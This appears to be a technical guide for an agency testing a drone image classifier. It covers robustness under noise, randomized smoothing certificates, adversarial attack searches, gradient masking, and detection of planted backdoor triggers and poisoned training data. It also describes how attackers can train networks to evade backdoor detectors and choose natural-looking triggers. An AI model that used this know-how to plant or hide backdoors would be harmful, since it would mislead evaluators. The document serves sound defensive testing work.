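If a classifier errs on one in a million noisy copies of an input rather than one in a hundred, the nearest error is only about twice as far from that input.

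The formula applies to one image at a time, whereas a severity curve averages over many. An average flip rate of 13% could mean that every image flips 13% of the time, or that 13% of images always flip and the rest never do. To estimate distances, the tester therefore needs many noisy copies of each image. With enough copies, the estimate is fairly stable. If 1,000 copies produce ten errors, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, but the corresponding distances only fall from 0.26 to 0.21.

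A tester who can see logits or probabilities can estimate the flat-boundary distance without waiting for errors. Erichson and colleagues show that under small noise a logit changes by zero on average, with a standard deviation proportional to σ. The same holds for the margin, the gap between the top two logits. If the margin is m and noise at level σ gives it a standard deviation of s, the distance is about σm/s. In the earlier truck example the margin was 2.0. If noise at σ = 0.01 gave it a standard deviation of 0.1 (an invented figure), the boundary would be about 0.2 away. This estimate works only while the response stays linear. Erichson and colleagues found that the shift towards a backdoor's target class is strictly nonlinear, so very small noise would not reveal it.

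### When the boundary is not flat

*Robustness of Classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) examines how far an image must move in a random direction before its label changes. In N dimensions, only about 1/√N of a random movement goes towards any given boundary, so the image has to move roughly √N times the shortest distance to that boundary. For the drone images, √N is 388. The earlier ratio was only 167 because it was based on noise that causes an error 1% of the time, which is less noise than a typical error requires.

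They also considered an attacker who can combine only m randomly chosen directions. The smallest successful perturbation is then about √(N/m) times the shortest distance, so an attacker with 1% of the directions needs a perturbation only ten times as long. For the truck image, its length would be 2.3, or about one and a half steps per value, which would still be hard to see. In tests on four networks, with m between 1% and 100% of N, the average result was within 10% of the prediction.

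Fawzi and colleagues prove that the relation also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. For purely random noise, their condition is extremely strict. At the drone classifier's image size and a distance of 0.23, it requires a radius of curvature above 170,000, although the two most different images possible are only 388 apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the formula can still hold for networks that fail it, but the evidence for using it on real networks is mainly experimental. *Robustness of Classifiers to Uniform ℓp and Gaussian Noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the analysis to sparse noise, rounding and correlated noise, and reports that its bounds also accurately predicted the behaviour of deep image classifiers.

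Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the flat-boundary line. An attack search can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter than those plotted.

The estimate can be wrong in either direction. If a thin region of misclassified inputs extends towards the image, noise rarely lands in it, and the nearest error is closer than the formula suggests. If several boundaries surround the image, each contributes some of the noise errors, so the nearest may be farther away. For example, if nine flat boundaries at the same distance contributed equally to the 1% error rate, each would be about 0.31 away instead of 0.23. In Ford and colleagues' tests, the adversarially trained network deviated most from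 the line, with its nearest errors farther away than the line predicts.

One of their photographs, of a panda, shows why the tester should count every wrong label. With noise at σ = 0.08, the network labeled it "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, which implies a distance of 0.246 to that class. An attack aimed at that class succeeded at a distance of 0.189, but an attack aimed at any wrong class succeeded at 0.024.

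MNIST was a clear exception. An adversarially trained network that resisted small attacks had 78.2% accuracy in noise at σ = 0.3, while an ordinary network had 96.9%. The adversarially trained network had apparently learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones. A tester who ranked the two networks by accuracy in noise would have chosen the one more vulnerable to small attacks.

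The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a bound that holds for any boundary shape, but it applies to noisy images instead of clean ones. If at least 1% of noisy copies are misclassified at σ = 0.10, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. A flat boundary gives the largest median distance possible for that error rate. The measured error rate therefore sets an upper limit on how robust the noisy copies can be, but no lower limit.

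### Randomized smoothing

To obtain a lower limit, the agency would have to change the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replace the original classifier f with a smoothed classifier g. For any image, g returns the label that f would give most often to noisy copies of it. To certify the label of one image, the tester:

1. chooses a noise level σ and runs a small number of noisy copies through f, typically 100, to guess the winning label;
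2. runs a much larger number of fresh copies, typically 100,000, and counts the votes for that label;
3. calculates a lower confidence bound p on the label's true vote share, usually at 99.9% confidence;
4. reports no result if p is one half or less, and otherwise reports the label with a certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Within that radius, no perturbation can change g's label. The general formula is R = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)], where p_A is a lower bound on the top label's share and p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's. Setting p_B to 1 − p_A gives the simpler version.

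The proof shows that, among all classifiers that would give the winning label a share of at least p, the easiest to attack has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's perturbation. In this worst case, a perturbation of length r lowers the winning label's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The distance estimate for f assumed a flat boundary, but here the flat boundary is the worst possible case, so the guarantee for g holds whatever the real boundary's shape.

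Suppose the network labels 99% of the noisy copies of the truck image at σ = 0.10 as "truck". The table gives the radius at 99.9% confidence for two sample sizes.

| Noisy copies | Radius if 99% say "truck" | Radius if all say "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

Even complete agreement gives a limited radius, because a finite sample can't show that the true share is exactly 100%. The 99.9% confidence applies to the random draws for one image, so if the agency certified 2,000 images, it should expect up to about two false certificates.

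The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier g, not the original model f. Suppose f gives wrong answers in a thin region only 0.01 from the truck image. Few noisy copies land in that region, so it hardly affects the vote, and g could still have a certified radius of 0.23. An agency that certified g but deployed f would have no guarantee. Even g's certified label could be wrong, because certification only establishes that the label is stable.

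*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that the bound depends only on the vote share, the noise level and the radius. The agency could therefore smooth a sealed unit that returns only labels, if it can add the noise after all resizing and filtering. But f needs to classify noisy images well, and networks trained only on clean images often don't. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with noise and obtained the following results on ImageNet.

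| Radius | Accuracy of g on clean images | Share correct and certified to that radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

These radii are small. Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change 1,000 pixel values by only about 8 steps out of 255 each. A 20-by-20-pixel orange panel that changed every colour value it covered by 0.5 would produce a perturbation of length about 17, so none of these certificates would apply to it.

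Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Voting over 100 copies without computing a certificate took 0.15 seconds, but g declined to answer for 12% of images. An attacker can raise that share by altering images so that the vote is nearly tied, which could be a serious problem for a drone operator even though g never gives a false label.

### Searching for an attack directly

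In a direct search, the tester sets a limit on the perturbation, often a maximum change ε to each input value, and looks for an adversarial example within that limit.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard method. The attack needs a loss, a number that grows as the classifier becomes less confident in the right label. With the weights, the tester can calculate the loss's gradient, which shows how a small change to each input value would affect it. One step of the attack is:

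x_next = P(x + η∇L(x))

Here x is the current image, ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss and η is the step size. P moves the result back to the nearest image within the limit. When the limit applies to each value separately, the attack usually uses only the gradient's signs, so every value moves up or down by the same amount. The tester starts from the original image or a random point nearby and repeats the step, often 100 times or more.

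Finding an adversarial example proves that the model is vulnerable, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was poor. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identify PGD's fixed step size and its usual loss as two common causes of failure. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that use different losses and halve the step size when progress stalls. The third, FAB, also uses gradients but searches differently. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, with up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

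Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was more than ten percentage points lower. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, so a tester who can also design an attack for the particular model shouldn't stop when the model passes AutoAttack.

A noise test doesn't require access to the model's weights and is hard to get badly wrong, but it rarely finds the worst case. An attack search finds errors at much smaller perturbations when its gradients are useful. Running both lets the tester check one result against the other. If the flat-boundary estimate from the noise test places an error 0.23 from the input and the search finds none within 2.0, the boundary may be unusually curved, but it is at least as likely that the search is broken.

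### Masked gradients

Gradient masking occurs when a model has errors near an input but its gradients don't lead to them. PGD then fails to find these errors, so the model looks robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three mechanisms. Some defences include a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding. Others add randomness, so the gradient differs each time the attacker calculates it. Others pass the image through a network many times in succession, which can make the gradient vanish or grow out of control. An honest supplier can cause the same problem by compressing images before classification. In that case, the tester can calculate gradients through a smooth approximation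 of the compression and check the resulting images on the real system. For random defences, testers usually average the gradient over many draws.

Very large logits can also cause masking. Once the probability of the right label is almost exactly 100%, the usual loss hardly changes when the image does, so its gradient rounds to zero. Croce and Hein showed that PGD was ineffective against a published CIFAR-10 model because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which leaves every predicted label unchanged, made the same attack much more effective.

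Several checks can expose masking:

- **Remove the limit.** An attacker who may change every pixel freely can turn a truck image into a bus image, so an attack that still fails is broken.
- **Try an attack without gradients.** According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), a black-box attack that succeeds where white-box attacks fail is a strong sign of masking.
- **Change the loss or rescale the logits.** A large fall in accuracy means that the first attack was too weak.
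- **Add random noise.** Ford and colleagues tested several defences already known to mask gradients and found that none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A supplier who claims much better resistance to small attacks but can show no improvement in noise should have to explain why.

Passing these checks does not rule out masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat a standard list of five warning signs as a sufficient test, although some masked models do not show them. They were particularly concerned with networks that inject random noise internally. The noise check can also raise a false alarm, as with the MNIST network described earlier, which resisted small attacks but did badly in noise.

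### Corruption scores as a predictor

Ford and colleagues argued that corruption robustness and adversarial robustness are closely related, and that improving one should usually improve the other. Their results on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of the corruption benchmark, support this for noise but not for every corruption. The table gives accuracy averaged over severity levels.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with noise (σ = 0.1) |
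|---|---|---|---|
| All corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 81.8% | 91.1% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

Adversarial training made the network much better in noise and glass blur but worse in fog and low contrast. The two hardened networks have almost the same overall score, although the adversarially trained one resists small attacks better.

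More recent evidence suggests a weaker relation. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared the accuracy of 118 vision models under AutoAttack with their scores on 106 other benchmarks. A model's average score on the benchmarks for distorted images and unfamiliar data explained at most 27% of the variation in adversarial accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.5. At the strongest attack level, the relation was no longer statistically significant. Correlations for individual benchmarks ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a tester's conclusion could depend heavily on the choice of benchmark.

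Hoak and colleagues used very small attacks, with perturbations of at most 1/255, because the limits normally used in benchmarks can reduce accuracy to zero and leave nothing to compare. They also had to exclude seven models because altered or masked gradients prevented AutoAttack from running. Those models came from a family that earlier work had described as more robust, and Hoak and colleagues suggest that this work may have overestimated the family's robustness.

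*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports an experiment that narrowed an internal layer of image networks trained on CIFAR-10. As the layer narrowed, accuracy on corrupted images fell from 77.2% to 50.2% along with clean accuracy, while adversarial robustness was low at every width. Ranking these networks by corruption accuracy would therefore have been useless for predicting their resistance to attack.

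*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) cites a 2021 result in which training with random perturbations improved reliability under random perturbations but left worst-case robustness near zero. Ford and colleagues had found that such training moderately improved resistance to small attacks. The two results are compatible, because a network can double its distance to the nearest error and still fail at the usual attack limit. On CIFAR-10, that limit lets each value change by up to 8 steps, which allows a perturbation with a length of up to 1.7, several times the distances in the table for σ = 0.10.

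Part of the remaining correlation may just reflect clean accuracy, as a good mCE can. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a large comparison of image classifiers, scores the two kinds of robustness separately and reports adversarial accuracy relative to clean accuracy to reduce this effect. The agency could do the same when comparing suppliers.

### How robust the best-known models are

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, is still the usual reference for adversarial robustness. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 models in its main CIFAR-10 track and 30 in its ImageNet track. The newest CIFAR-10 entries were from 2024, so the leaderboard may not include the latest methods.

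*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested RobustBench models on 1,000 ImageNet images, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 100-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mo 2022, Swin-B | 75.3% | 42.3% | 38.8% |
| Chen 2024, Wide ResNet-50-2 | 69.6% | 48.4% | 42.4% |
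| Rodríguez-Muñoz 2024, Swin-B | 79.1% | 55.6% | 53.1% |
| Singh 2023, ConvNeXt-S | 75.0% | 56.1% | 53.6% |

Other models in the comparison did better against PGD. But these models were built specifically to resist attack, and they still misclassify between about 28% and 48% of the images they would otherwise classify correctly, under changes that most people would barely notice. AutoAttack found more failures than PGD on every one of these models, by up to six percentage points.

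Progress on corruptions has been much faster. Li and colleagues found that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers on their artificial distortions. A modern classifier can therefore have an excellent corruption score and still be easy to attack. The agency shouldn't assume the drone classifier is an exception unless the supplier trained it for adversarial robustness and an independent search confirms the result.

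### What a passed noise test supports

Passing a noise test is evidence that a network is robust to random noise of the kind and strength tested. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) calls this property probabilistic robustness, the probability that a prediction stays the same under random perturbations. Measuring it is useful even if no attacker ever appears, because a drone's sensor produces random noise on every flight.

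A perfect score on noisy copies is weak evidence that a classifier can resist attacks. Suppose the classifier correctly labels all 1,000 noisy copies of the truck image at σ = 0.10. By the rule of thumb for zero events, its true error rate could still be about 0.3%. If the boundary is flat, that rate would put the nearest error only 0.27 from the original image. A change of that size, spread evenly, would alter each value by less than a fifth of a step. A curved boundary could put the nearest error even closer.

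A failed noise test is more informative than a passed one, because frequent errors in mild noise usually mean that much smaller, deliberately chosen changes will also cause errors. The agency could therefore reject the classifier without running an attack search. If the classifier passes, the agency should ask for the weights and run AutoAttack with the masking checks. If the supplier refuses, the agency can run Square Attack on a unit that returns probabilities, or a label-only search on one that doesn't. It should report the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks, along with the perturbation limit and the number of queries. That figure would not cover stickers or other physical attacks, which can change part of an image far more than these limits allow.

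## Testing a trained model for a hidden trigger

An attack search shows how easily an opponent could fool the drone classifier, but not whether someone has planted a backdoor in it. Before it accepts the model, the agency has only clean images and doesn't know what a trigger would look like. STRIP can't help because it needs an image that already contains the trigger. The agency has to look for side effects of a backdoor in the network's response to other inputs, and most tests look for the same one. A trigger that turns any vehicle into a "bus" gives the network a shortcut to that class, so unusually small changes should be enough to make it label other images "bus".

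### Noise-response curves

The cheapest way to look for a shortcut is to add strong random noise and see where the predictions go. Erichson and colleagues raise σ in steps and record how often the network gives a confident answer. For n noisy inputs and a confidence threshold γ, their score is:

T(σ, γ) = (number of noisy inputs whose highest class probability exceeds γ) / n

They call the plot of T against σ a titration curve, after the chemist's method of gradually adding a solution until a reaction occurs. As σ rose, the score climbed quickly towards 100% in their backdoored networks but slowly in clean ones.

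They attribute the difference to the target class acting as a "sink" for noisy images. In a four-class demonstration, they put a 3-by-3-pixel trigger on 10% of the training images, made class 0 the target, and tracked the average logits as they raised σ from 0 to 10. Noise had little effect on the clean network. In the backdoored one, images from the other three classes drifted towards class 0. The sink description doesn't fully explain the effect. A plausible cause is that the network has learned to let a few pixel values override the rest of the picture, and strong noise sometimes produces enough of those values.

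The score counts confident answers for any class, so the tester should also record the class of each answer. As a hypothetical example, if 97% of noise images produced a confident answer and nearly all of those answers were "bus", then "bus" would be the suspected target.

The table gives the scores for networks with the 3-by-3 trigger at γ = 0.95. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

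| Network and dataset | σ | Clean network | Backdoored networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 4 | 11.1% | 65.9–96.6% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.9% | 93.6–99.9% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0.4% | 96.0–99.9% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.0% | 98.8–99.9% |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.3% | 43.6–99.9% |

Another 15 networks, whose trigger was a watermark spread over the image, all scored 100%. Each test took less than two seconds. The test needed no real images, because pure noise gave almost the same curves as noisy photographs. When the researchers made the trigger too faint to work, the score also fell, which suggests that the score responds to a working backdoor and not just to altered training data.

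These results are weaker evidence than the wide gaps suggest. Erichson and colleagues chose each σ after seeing the curves, picking one where clean and backdoored networks differed greatly, and each row includes only one clean network. The best σ ranged from 4 to 100, so a buyer without a comparable clean network would not know which to use. A clean network can also produce a rising curve if its training stopped early, as one of their experiments shows.

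The noise is also extreme, with a standard deviation (σ = 10) ten times the full range of the drone classifier's pixel values. If the system clipped values to between 0 and 1, about 96% of them would become exactly 0 or 1, and the network would not receive the intended kind of noise. To run the test as published, the agency would have to feed numbers directly into the network, bypassing the software that reads image files.

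A tester who has the model's weights can also calculate how strongly each pixel of a noisy image affects the logits. On a backdoored CIFAR-10 network, a map of the largest effects highlighted the corner where the trigger would appear.

### Test images designed to expose a backdoor

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, in *Universal Litmus Patterns* (2020), replaced random noise with a few carefully designed images. Their method has four steps:

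1. Train hundreds of clean and backdoored networks on the same task.
2. Feed up to ten test images to each network, and give the resulting logits to a simple classifier that labels the network clean or poisoned.
3. Adjust the pixels of the test images and the classifier together until the labels are as accurate as possible.
4. Feed the finished images to the suspect network and read the classifier's verdict.

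The last step takes about 20 milliseconds and requires only the suspect network's logits. The first step takes nearly all the computation. Kolouri and colleagues trained between 1,000 and 2,000 networks for each dataset and architecture, and held back some networks with different triggers for testing.

The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned network gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. With ten patterns, the reported AUC was 1.00 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 0.90 and 0.96 for two architectures on German traffic signs, and 0.92 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

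In the same experiment, Kolouri and colleagues also tried random images in place of the designed ones. The AUC was then at least 0.86 on MNIST but between 0.50 and 0.68 on the other datasets. This result bears on the noise-response test but does not replicate the titration curves, because the experiment used at most ten noise images, at one strength, and did not measure the share of confident answers. Each of its backdoors also worked on only one class of image, while those of Erichson and colleagues worked on every class. Pure noise belongs to no class, so it is less likely to set off a backdoor that only makes the model mistake trucks for buses. The agency should therefore not treat a flat noise-response curve as evidence against a backdoor of that kind.

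The designed patterns work best on triggers like those in the training library, which were small patches. Patterns developed on 7-by-7-pixel triggers had an AUC of 0.83 on 5-by-5 triggers, and those developed on 5-by-5 triggers had an AUC of 0.80 on 7-by-7 triggers. Kolouri and colleagues confirmed that an attacker who has both the patterns and the classifier can train a network to pass the test, so an agency that builds such a test should keep it secret from its suppliers.

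### Perturbations that transfer between images

An ordinary adversarial perturbation that makes a network misclassify one image of a truck often has no effect on another. In a backdoored network, a search for adversarial perturbations tends to find one close to the trigger, which works on nearly every image. In *TOP*, Huster and Ekwedike (2021) used this difference to test for backdoors, given the network's weights and a small set of clean images.

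The tester runs an attack such as PGD on each of n images to get n perturbations, then adds every perturbation to every image. If δ_j is the perturbation calculated for image j, two measures summarise the n² results:

fool rate = (number of pairs for which f(x_i + δ_j) ≠ f(x_i)) / n²

fool concentration = (largest number of pairs whose label changes to the same class) / n²

Suppose the agency uses 50 drone images, which make 2,500 pairs, and 1,100 labels change, 900 of them to "bus". The fool rate is then 0.44 and the fool concentration is 0.36. The fool concentration is more suspicious because all 900 of those changes are to the same class.

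On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, two clean networks had fool concentrations of 0.02 and 0.03, while eight poisoned networks had concentrations between 0.15 and 0.77. Huster and Ekwedike designed two of the triggers to be difficult. One reflected three pixels about their average values, and the other flipped a single pixel in a way that preserved its distribution within each class. Neither trigger added a fixed pattern to the image, but both raised the fool concentration to at least 0.60.

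No single attack strength suits every network, so Huster and Ekwedike measure fool concentration at many strengths and combine the results with logistic regression to estimate the probability that the network is poisoned. The AUC was 0.87, 0.85 and 0.83 in the first three rounds of TrojAI, a US government benchmark of clean and poisoned networks. In the third round, it was 0.90 for polygon triggers but 0.79 for triggers that recolour the whole image like a photo filter. The search has to allow changes resembling the trigger, so they added a separate search over filters.

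### Comparing internal responses

Two perturbations can look different but exploit the same shortcut inside the network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020), use this to build a detector that needs the weights and at least one clean image per class. For each class k, the tester:

1. searches for one small patch that changes the labels of images outside class k but leaves images of class k alone;
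2. searches separately, for each image outside class k, for a patch that changes its label to k;
3. compares the network's internal responses to the two patched versions of each image, just before the final layers;
4. flags the network if the responses are very similar for most images.

The detector measures similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two lists of internal values, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The similarities cluster near 1 for a target class but are widely scattered for a clean class, where the two patches have no common shortcut. With a threshold of 0.7, the detector passed 84 of 85 clean networks and flagged 82 of 85 poisoned ones, a false alarm rate of 1.2% and a miss rate of 3.5%.

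A second version needs no clean images. It starts from random noise and searches for a patch that produces the strongest possible internal response, then measures how much the patch raises each class's logit on average. In a backdoored network, one class's logit rises far more than the others. This version had an AUC of 0.99, though it was tested on only 10 clean and 10 poisoned networks. The recovered patches often resembled the real trigger's shape, sometimes in a different colour or position. On 40 networks, half of them with clean-label poisoning, the AUC was 0.92.

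Both versions assume a trigger that works on almost any image. They become less reliable as the backdoor becomes weaker:

| Share of training images poisoned | Trigger success rate | AUC with a few clean images | AUC with no clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 82% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 0.7% | 65% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 0.82 | 0.70 |

A trigger that works 30% of the time could still be useful to an opponent who can put orange panels on a hundred vehicles. Most of these experiments measure detection rates on backdoors that work almost every time, so those rates would overstate the agency's chance of finding a less reliable one.

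### Reconstructing the trigger

Wang, Zhang and colleagues were building on an earlier method, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which looks for the smallest patch that sends every image to a given class. A mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, sets where the patch goes and how much of the original it covers. A pattern Δ sets its colours. The patched image is:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

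For each class, the tester searches for the mask m and pattern Δ that minimise the classification loss for that class plus λ times the sum of the mask values. The tester adjusts λ during the search so that the patch still makes the model assign more than 99% of the clean images to that class. A class with a planted trigger should need a much smaller patch than the others.

The method decides whether a mask is much smaller by comparing the classes with each other. Suppose the ten patches for the drone classifier have these mask sizes in pixels (invented figures): 210 for "bus", and 820, 880, 940, 980, 1,020, 1,060, 1,100, 1,180 and 1,250 for the rest. The median is 1,000. The median distance from it, known as the median absolute deviation, is 110. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives about 163, which is on the scale of a standard deviation. "Bus" is 790 below the median, so its anomaly index is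 790/163, or 4.8. The method flags any class whose mask is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2.

In the original experiments, all six backdoored networks had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. The reconstructed patch usually appeared where the real trigger had been, which gives an investigator something to examine. The patch can be far smaller than the real trigger. For one face-recognition network, the trigger covered 3,481 pixels and the reconstruction covered 311.

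Other researchers had much worse results with the method:

| Who ran Neural Cleanse | Poisoned networks flagged | Clean networks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Yao and colleagues | 6 of 6 | None |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | 48 of 85 | 31 of 85 |
| Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY* | 180 of 252 | 332 of 552 |

Both later teams were presenting their own methods, and a poorly configured baseline can make a new method look better. But they also tested far more networks and more varied triggers. The six original successes do not justify using the published threshold without checking it on comparable networks.

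### Natural triggers

Many of the false alarms would persist even with better tuning, because features a network learns from clean data can act like a planted trigger. Liu, Shen and colleagues found a patch of 25 by 25 pixels that made a clean ImageNet network label 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch looked like a junco's eyes and beak, which the network had learned to recognize as signs of a junco.

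The problem is worst when two classes are similar. In one clean TrojAI network, two classes of artificial traffic sign were both blue octagons and differed only in a small central symbol. A trigger search found a patch resembling the second class's symbol and reported a backdoor. Of the 552 clean networks in that round, up to 40% had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. Liu, Shen and colleagues argue that tests based on sensitivity to perturbations have the same weakness, because an image of one class is naturally sensitive to changes that make it resemble a similar class.

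Allowing larger patches increases false positives. The planted polygons in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. One scanner, Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), examines internal neurons to narrow down the possible target classes before it reconstructs triggers. When its search allowed patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean networks.

EX-RAY tries to separate planted triggers from natural ones after a scanner has found a candidate. Suppose the scanner finds a patch that turns trucks into buses. EX-RAY first finds the smallest set of internal features that distinguishes trucks from buses, meaning that swapping those features between a truck image and a bus image also swaps the labels. It then does the same for plain truck images and truck images with the patch. Each result is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, M₁ and M₂, with one number per feature.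 The patch counts as natural if the lists overlap enough:

sum of min(M₁, M₂) > β × min(sum of M₁, sum of M₂)

The tester sets the minimum overlap, β, between 0 and 1. A patch resembling a row of bus windows would use many of the features that distinguish buses from trucks, so EX-RAY would dismiss it as natural. An orange panel would use few of those features and remain suspicious. A patch whose overlap is below β can still count as natural if each set of features can replace the other in at least 80% of images.

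On the networks with polygon triggers in that round, ABS alone flagged 254 of 276 poisoned networks and 218 of 552 clean ones. After EX-RAY removed the patches it classified as natural, 198 poisoned and 19 clean networks were still flagged. The false alarm rate fell from 39% to 3%, but the miss rate rose from 8% to 28%. On separate test networks whose status the organisers kept secret, the AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.89.

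In one of the networks EX-RAY missed, the victim and target classes differed mainly in whether their borders were red or white, and the planted trigger happened to be a red polygon. An attacker could deliberately choose a trigger that resembles a natural difference between classes, such as a row of windows painted on the side of a truck. EX-RAY would then have little basis for calling the trigger planted. This would matter more for the agency's legal questions than for the drone operator's safety, because either kind of trigger puts the operator at risk.

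Retraining the network may also help distinguish a planted backdoor from a natural weakness. Liu, Shen and colleagues retrained five clean and five poisoned CIFAR-10 networks to ignore the patches they had found, then searched again. The average patch needed to exploit a planted backdoor grew from 19 to 97 pixels, while the average for natural triggers grew only from 26 to 60. Five networks of each kind are too few to establish a rule, but a weakness that is hard to train away is more likely to be natural.

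### Choosing a threshold

Each method produces a number, and someone must set the threshold above which the agency rejects the model. Ideally, the agency would run the test on many clean networks with the same architecture and task and choose a threshold that few of them exceed, but it usually has only a handful of such networks.

If the agency sets the threshold at the highest score among n clean reference networks, the chance that another clean network exceeds it is 1/(n + 1), provided that the new network is comparable to the others. That chance is 50% with one reference network and 5% with 19. This is a reason for caution about the noise-response results, which relied on one clean network for each architecture, although a score of 99.9% against 0.4% is more persuasive than a small difference would be.

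The agency may be able to make its own references by training several networks on images it trusts. These networks should be fully trained and use the supplier's architecture if the agency knows it. Poisoning a few more with a known trigger would give a rough idea of the miss rate. Huster and Ekwedike found that even one clean and one poisoned network were enough to calibrate their detector to an AUC above 0.8 on networks with polygon triggers. Calibration carried over less well to different networks, with AUCs from 0.68 to 0.88 when they calibrated on one TrojAI round and tested on another.

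With no reference networks, the agency can compare classes within the model, as *Neural Cleanse* does, but the usual anomaly-index threshold of 2 gives too many false alarms when a model has several classes. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, each clean class would have a 2.3% chance of falling far enough below the median to be flagged. Across ten classes, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 21%. A threshold of about 2.6 would reduce that chance to 5% and would still have caught all six of the original backdoored networks. The problem grows with the number of classes. For a poisoned face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, the same calculation gives about 29 false flags, and the experiment produced 23. Ten classes also give only a rough estimate of the normal spread, so the agency should treat an index between 2 and 3 as inconclusive and run another test.

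The threshold also depends on how common poisoned models are. Suppose one supplied model in 100 has a backdoor (an invented figure) and the error rates match those for polygon triggers. A model that ABS flags then has only about a 2% chance of being poisoned. If EX-RAY does not reject the patch ABS found, the chance rises to about 17%. That would justify delaying acceptance and demanding the training data, but not accusing the supplier. If the model passes both tests, the chance falls from 1% to about 0.3%.

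All these error rates come from experiments between 2019 and 2021, mostly on convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters. An agency buying a classifier with a newer architecture should not reuse a threshold from those experiments. It should at least first run the test on a clean network of the same type, preferably one it has trained on its own drone images.

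## Testing for poisoning in the training data

An agency that receives the supplier's training images as well as the network can search those images for poisoned examples. It trains its own network on the suspect data and studies how that network responds to each image. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) calls this a home-field advantage, because the attacker cannot interfere once the defender has the data. The advantage disappears if a dishonest supplier hands over a copy with the poisoned images removed. The agency is therefore safer if it screens the data and then deploys a network that it trained itself.

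### Transforming every training image

Chen, Wu and Wang (2022), in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, apply the idea of a perturbation test to the training set. They measure how far an image's features, the internal values that a network calculates just before its final layer, move when the image changes:

FCT(x) = ‖f(x) − f(τ(x))‖²

Here f(x) is the list of features for image x, τ is the transformation, and the result is the squared distance between the two lists. FCT stands for feature consistency towards transformations, although a high value means low consistency. The tester:

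1. trains a network on the suspect data for a few passes, so that it learns any backdoor;
2. rotates and skews each training image and calculates its FCT;
3. treats the 5% of images that moved most as poisoned and the 20% that moved least as clean, and leaves the other 75% undecided.

In a backdoored network, poisoned images of different objects have similar features because the trigger dominates those features. Chen and colleagues found that after the transformation, the poisoned images moved back towards their true classes, while clean images moved much less. They suggest that the network overfits the trigger, which varies far less between images than the objects do.

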